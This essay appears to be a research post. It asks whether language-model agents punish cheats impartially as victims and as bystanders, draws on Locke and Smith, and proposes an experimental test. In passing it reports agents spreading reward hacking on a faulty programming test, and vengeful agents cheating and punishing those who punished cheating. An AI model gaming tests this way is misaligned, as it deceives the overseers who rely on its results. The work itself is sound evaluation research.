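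Likewise, 3 does not follow from 1. An agent that never punishes has no gap, and neither does one that fines everybody 8 points. An agent that fined cooperators 8 points and cheats 2 in both roles would also have no gap. Some of the models Teo tested came close to this, punishing high contributors more than low ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a review of research on norms in language models, describes an experiment in which agents could punish those who failed to punish cheats. When the experimenters prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of the ten runs, and they punished those who punished cheating. Agents like these might treat wrongs to themselves and wrongs to others alike while enforcing the opposite of the norm.

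To test for impartial enforcement, an experiment needs cooperators as well as cheats. For each role, let *D* be the average fine on cheats minus the average fine on cooperators. Impartial enforcement requires *D* to be positive and equal in both roles, and cooperators to be equally safe from fines in both. The reversed gap in Goeschl and Jarke's experiment was misleading because, although bystanders spent more than victims on punishing cheats, their *D* was slightly smaller.

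### Two ways to close the gap

In *Of the State of Nature*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the philosopher John Locke argued that everyone may punish an offender where there is no government. He reasoned that nobody there has natural authority over anybody else, so if one person may punish an offence, all may. The injured person also has a right to reparation for the damage. A magistrate may pardon the crime but can't waive the reparation, because only the victim can do that.

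Locke expected readers to object that people are bad judges in their own case. He agreed, and thought this was a reason to have a government with a neutral judge. He thought people go too far in their own cases out of passion and revenge, and are also "too remiss in other men's" out of indifference.

On this view, a positive gap between an agent's fines as a victim and as a bystander can combine two faults. Suppose the right fine for a theft is 30 points, and an agent fines the thief 45 as a victim and 15 as a bystander. Half of the 30-point gap is vengeance and half is neglect. A developer could close the gap by setting both fines to 15, 30 or 45, but only 30 would be right.

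Locke thought that a punishment should be severe enough to make the offence a bad bargain. In Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game, that means taking more than 1 point for each point the dictator withholds. Victims took about 1.36 points, 0.36 above this minimum, and bystanders took about 0.62, 0.38 below it. This assumes that every offence is detected. If half go undetected, the minimum doubles to 2 points, and the victims were too lenient as well.

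Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that to compare our own interests fairly with someone else's, we must view both as a third person with no connection to either would. Real onlookers don't automatically judge this fairly. Smith thought that an onlooker's anger always falls short of the victim's, partly because the onlooker also fears for what the offender may suffer. He therefore held that victims should lower their resentment until an onlooker can share it, but not give it up altogether, because we despise people who submit tamely to insults.

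Smith also described two schools of moralists who tried to correct people's bias towards themselves. One wanted us to feel more for others, and the other, which included the Stoics, wanted us to take our own misfortunes as calmly as we take a neighbour's. He thought that both went too far. A developer can likewise make a model harsher as a bystander or milder as a victim. In Li and Shirado's mismatched games, Gemini 2.0 Flash punished in every run in both roles, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking punished in 74 runs as a victim and 81 as a bystander. Neither model showed a clear gap between the roles, but Flash Thinking punished less often in both.

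### When a victim may do more

A positive gap isn't always a fault. A victim who takes more from an offender than a bystander would may be claiming reparation. If a thief takes 30 points, a bystander might fine him 30, while the victim might fine him 30 and also take back her own 30. The thief loses twice as much to the victim, but her punishment is no harsher. (This doesn't excuse the victims in the dictator game, because nobody received the points they deducted.)

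Victims also tend to know more than bystanders. The customer at the market knows whether she told the trader to keep the change, which would mean there was no violation. A stranger who can't rule that out should be slower to punish, and the definition allows for this because the quality of the evidence is one of the circumstances. An impartial agent may therefore have a positive gap when it knows less as a bystander, but the gap should disappear when it has the same evidence in both roles.

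It is harder to say what difference the victim's standing should make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, unrelated third parties can rebuke, blame and punish a wrongdoer, but many philosophers think that only the victim can forgive him, just as only a creditor can cancel a debt. Others extend this power to some people connected to the victim or the wrongdoer. If victims have an option that strangers lack, they may sometimes punish less than strangers without being biased. A stranger may also wait to see whether the victim complains before punishing, which would tend to make victims punish more than strangers. In both cases the privilege belongs to whoever suffers the wrong, so an agent that follows such a rule impartially will grant it to other victims, including any the agent has cheated.

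Even if the victim forgives the offender, someone may still be entitled to punish him. Locke held that the right to punish belongs to everyone, so the victim can waive only what the offender owes her. Philosophers disagree about whether a victim can forgive an offender and still punish him.

### Why might an agent punish more as a bystander?

GPT-4o punished far more often as a bystander, but it faced a different violation in each role. If a model still punished more as a bystander when the violation was the same, there would be at least five possible explanations, each needing a different check.

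The model might be forgiving. A forgiving agent still judges that the act was wrong and that the offender had no good excuse. It should become more lenient if the offender apologises and less lenient if he cheats it a third time. Both changes should be larger when the agent is the victim, since it has no standing to forgive a wrong done to a stranger. An agent that lets the third offence go as easily as the first is closer to condoning, which some philosophers understand as failing to resist a wrong strongly enough.

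An agent that punishes equally in both roles might be trying not to look vengeful rather than being impartial, since people tend to think worse of victims who punish. Experimenters can test this by hiding the punishment from the other players, as *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* hid it from the trustee. If a model then punishes more harshly as a victim than as a bystander, it was probably protecting its image. If nothing changes, that is weaker evidence against this explanation, because the user or developer can still see a fine that is hidden from the other players.

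Training may also have taught the model to put others first in general. Li and Shirado suggest that models are spontaneously cooperative because developers train them on human feedback that favours helpful behavior. Experimenters could test for a general habit of putting others first by using accidental losses. Suppose a computer error takes 30 points from the model and 30 from another player, and the experimenters sometimes offer the model a refund for itself and sometimes one for the other player. If the model accepts refunds for the other player more readily than for itself, forgiveness can't be the reason, because nobody did anything wrong.

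A model that imitates published experiments would more likely produce a positive gap, since most of them found one. But it may also have been trained on accounts of FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiments, in which people punished more on behalf of others, or on statements about what a good bystander should do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* warns that a model is likely to recognise a prompt such as "You are participating in a public goods game" from its training data. If the model is imitating experiments, disguising the game should shrink the gap.

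In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), researchers disguised a public goods game as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated at a high rate, and o1-mini still tended strongly to defect, although it contributed somewhat more than before. This is mildly reassuring about cooperation, but the researchers ran the disguised version only once, and a model may recognise the structure of a familiar game under a new story.

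The most mundane explanation for the gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment is an artefact of the prompt. Experimenters can test for this by changing only the order of the options, their labels and the order in which the players appear, while keeping the game recognisable. An agent that was imitating would still recognise the game, so if the gap changes, the layout is at least partly responsible. If the gap remains after these changes but disappears in a disguised game, imitation is more likely.

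Several of these explanations may be true at once. For example, training a model to put others first could also make it more forgiving. The checks can show which explanations contribute to the gap, but they may not show exactly how much each one contributes.

### Easy to cheat in private

Anyone who knows that an agent defends others but overlooks wrongs to itself can exploit it, though the habit may seem admirable. Suppose a supplier gains 50 points by overcharging a purchasing agent and loses 100 if an agent reports him. If the agent reports 13% of the overcharges it suffers, he gains 37 points on average by cheating it. If it reports 98% of the overcharges it sees others suffer, he loses 48 on average by cheating someone else in front of it. (The percentages are GPT-4o's rates of punishment in Li and Shirado's two games, and the rest of the example is invented.) The supplier does best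 by cheating such agents only when no other agent is watching. If thousands of customers use the same model, he can cheat all of them this way.

An agent may have no right to forgive the losses. A purchasing agent spends its employer's money, so when it overlooks an overcharge, the employer pays. Locke held that a magistrate could not waive what an offender owed to a private person, and by the same reasoning only the employer can waive this debt. The agent should treat the overcharge as a wrong to its employer and be as strict about it as it is on behalf of strangers. Whether it does so may depend on how the loss is described, which experimenters could test by calling the same loss the agent's own in half of the runs and its employer's in the other half.

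### Punishing on weak evidence

Groups of AI agents need bystanders who speak up. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that after three rounds in networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating to pass a faulty programming test if honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if honest agents posted warnings. The warnings carried no penalty for the cheats, so bystanders may be able to limit cheating without punishing anyone.

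Punishing on suspicion is riskier because some suspects are innocent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deals are dishonest, and a bystander detects 90% of those but also mistakes 10% of the honest deals for cheating. If it punishes every suspect, it punishes 45 cheats and 95 honest traders, so about two thirds of those it punishes are innocent. A better-informed victim that misjudged only 1% of the honest deals would punish the same 45 cheats and about ten honest traders. An agent that was equally quick to punish in both roles would punish cheats equally often in each, but as a bystander it would punish ten times as many innocent people.

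Language models seem to expect bystanders to intervene more than people do. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected judgments from 871 people about 450 everyday violations, such as a man wearing his friend's underwear. They asked what family and close friends, more distant acquaintances, and strangers would do about each violation, and what they should do. People's answers depended heavily on how close the observer was to the violator:

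| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the violator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Acquaintance or coworker | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

Rai and colleagues interpret this as a judgment about standing, since a stranger who confronts someone may be breaking a norm herself. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, too often predicted sanctions where people expected none. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers should do rather than would do, the models' answers moved from gossip towards verbal confrontation, while people still favoured restraint. The commercial models did, however, expect inaction more often from strangers than from friends.

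These predictions are about human observers, and a model that expects others to intervene might not be quick to punish anyone itself. Still, a model that thinks observers should generally confront violators is likely to meddle when it is the observer. Punishing too much can also leave the punisher worse off. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude used costly punishment sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while agents running on Gemini punished too much and lost resources.

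### A test for impartial enforcement

Crockett and colleagues' Zurich experiment is a good starting point because it matched the payoffs of victims and bystanders. In an adapted version, the agent under test is always one of two investors who each hand 20 points to a trustee. The experimenters triple the points, so the trustee holds 120. He decides whether one investor gets back 30 points or nothing, and a computer decides for the other. The agent is the victim if the trustee returns nothing to it, and a bystander if he returns nothing to the other investor.

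The comparison uses only runs in which the computer happens to make the same choice as the trustee. After a violation, both investors therefore receive nothing and the trustee has 120 points, whichever role the agent is in. After a fair choice, each investor has 30 and the trustee has 60. The agent also receives the same evidence in both roles.

In a further set of runs, the agent learns that the trustee returned nothing to one investor and the computer returned nothing to the other, but not which investor the trustee's choice affected. The agent then knows what the trustee did and what everyone earned, and the one fact it lacks should make no difference to an impartial enforcer. In another set, the computer makes both choices, so the trustee has done nothing wrong.

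The agent then gets 40 more points and may fine the trustee 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60. The trustee gained 30 by returning nothing, so a fine of 30 cancels his gain. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) offered a choice between lenient, proportionate and harsh punishments, and the size of the fine measures the same distinction here. Each 15 points of the fine costs the agent 1, 5 or 10 points, depending on the run. Several prices are necessary because the models that Liu and colleagues tested responded less to cost than people did, and a model might ignore the price in one role but not the other. The trustee can't retaliate, and the players never meet again.

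In half of the runs, the agent can also have the experimenters pay 30 points to the investor the trustee cheated. This costs the agent nothing and doesn't affect the trustee, so reparation and punishment are separate choices. In the runs where the computer makes both choices, the experimenters sometimes offer the payment to the agent and sometimes to the other investor, to check for self-denial.

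The table gives invented average fines for five agents when each 15 points costs 5:

| Agent | Cheat, as victim | Cheat, as bystander | Cheat, role unknown | Fair trustee | Computer returned nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial enforcer | 36 | 35 | 36 | 1 | 2 |
| Vengeful | 48 | 20 | 34 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-denying | 6 | 36 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Dislikes being poorer | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
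| Fines everyone | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The agent that dislikes being poorer than the trustee is the easiest to mistake for an impartial enforcer. It punishes equally as victim and bystander, fines cheats heavily, and never fines a fair trustee, because after a fair choice it has 70 points and the trustee has 60. But it fines a trustee just as heavily when the computer made both choices, so it is punishing the trustee for having more points, not for the violation.

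An agent would count as impartial if it fined cheats about equally as a victim, as a bystander and when it didn't know its role, and hardly ever fined fair or merely lucky trustees in any role. The experimenters need to decide beforehand how much the fines can differ between roles, say by 5 points, and the whole margin of error for the difference has to fall within that limit. Failing to find a statistically significant difference is not enough, since a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real one. Fines may fall when punishing becomes more expensive or when the cheated investor has been compensated, but they should fall by about the same amount in both roles. If compensation reduced the agent's fines only when it was the victim, some of its punishment was probably a response to its own loss.

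This standard doesn't require the fines to be effective. An agent that fined cheats 12 points in every role would be impartial, but cheating would still earn the trustee 18 points. To meet Locke's standard as well, its average fine would have to exceed 30.

The experimenters should write at least 20 versions of the prompt, with different stories, scales and orders of options, and run each version several times in every condition. If the gap has a standard deviation of 8 points between versions, 20 versions give a margin of error of about 3.7 points, and 80 give about 1.8. Running the same 20 versions more times would hardly reduce the margin.

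Each version also has to preserve the structure of the game. When Chan and colleagues had people and a language model judge whether scenarios had the intended structure, the false positive rate was as high as 85% for the prisoner's dilemma. That was with a much older model, but checking is still easy. The experimenters can ask a fresh copy of the model how many points each player would have after every possible choice, and rewrite any version for which it gives wrong answers.

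None of this covers the case where the agent is the cheat. An extra set of runs could make the agent the trustee and let it set its own fine after it has kept an investor's money. An impartial enforcer would fine itself about as much as it fines others. Locke didn't expect this of people, because he thought someone unjust enough to injure his brother was unlikely to condemn himself for it.
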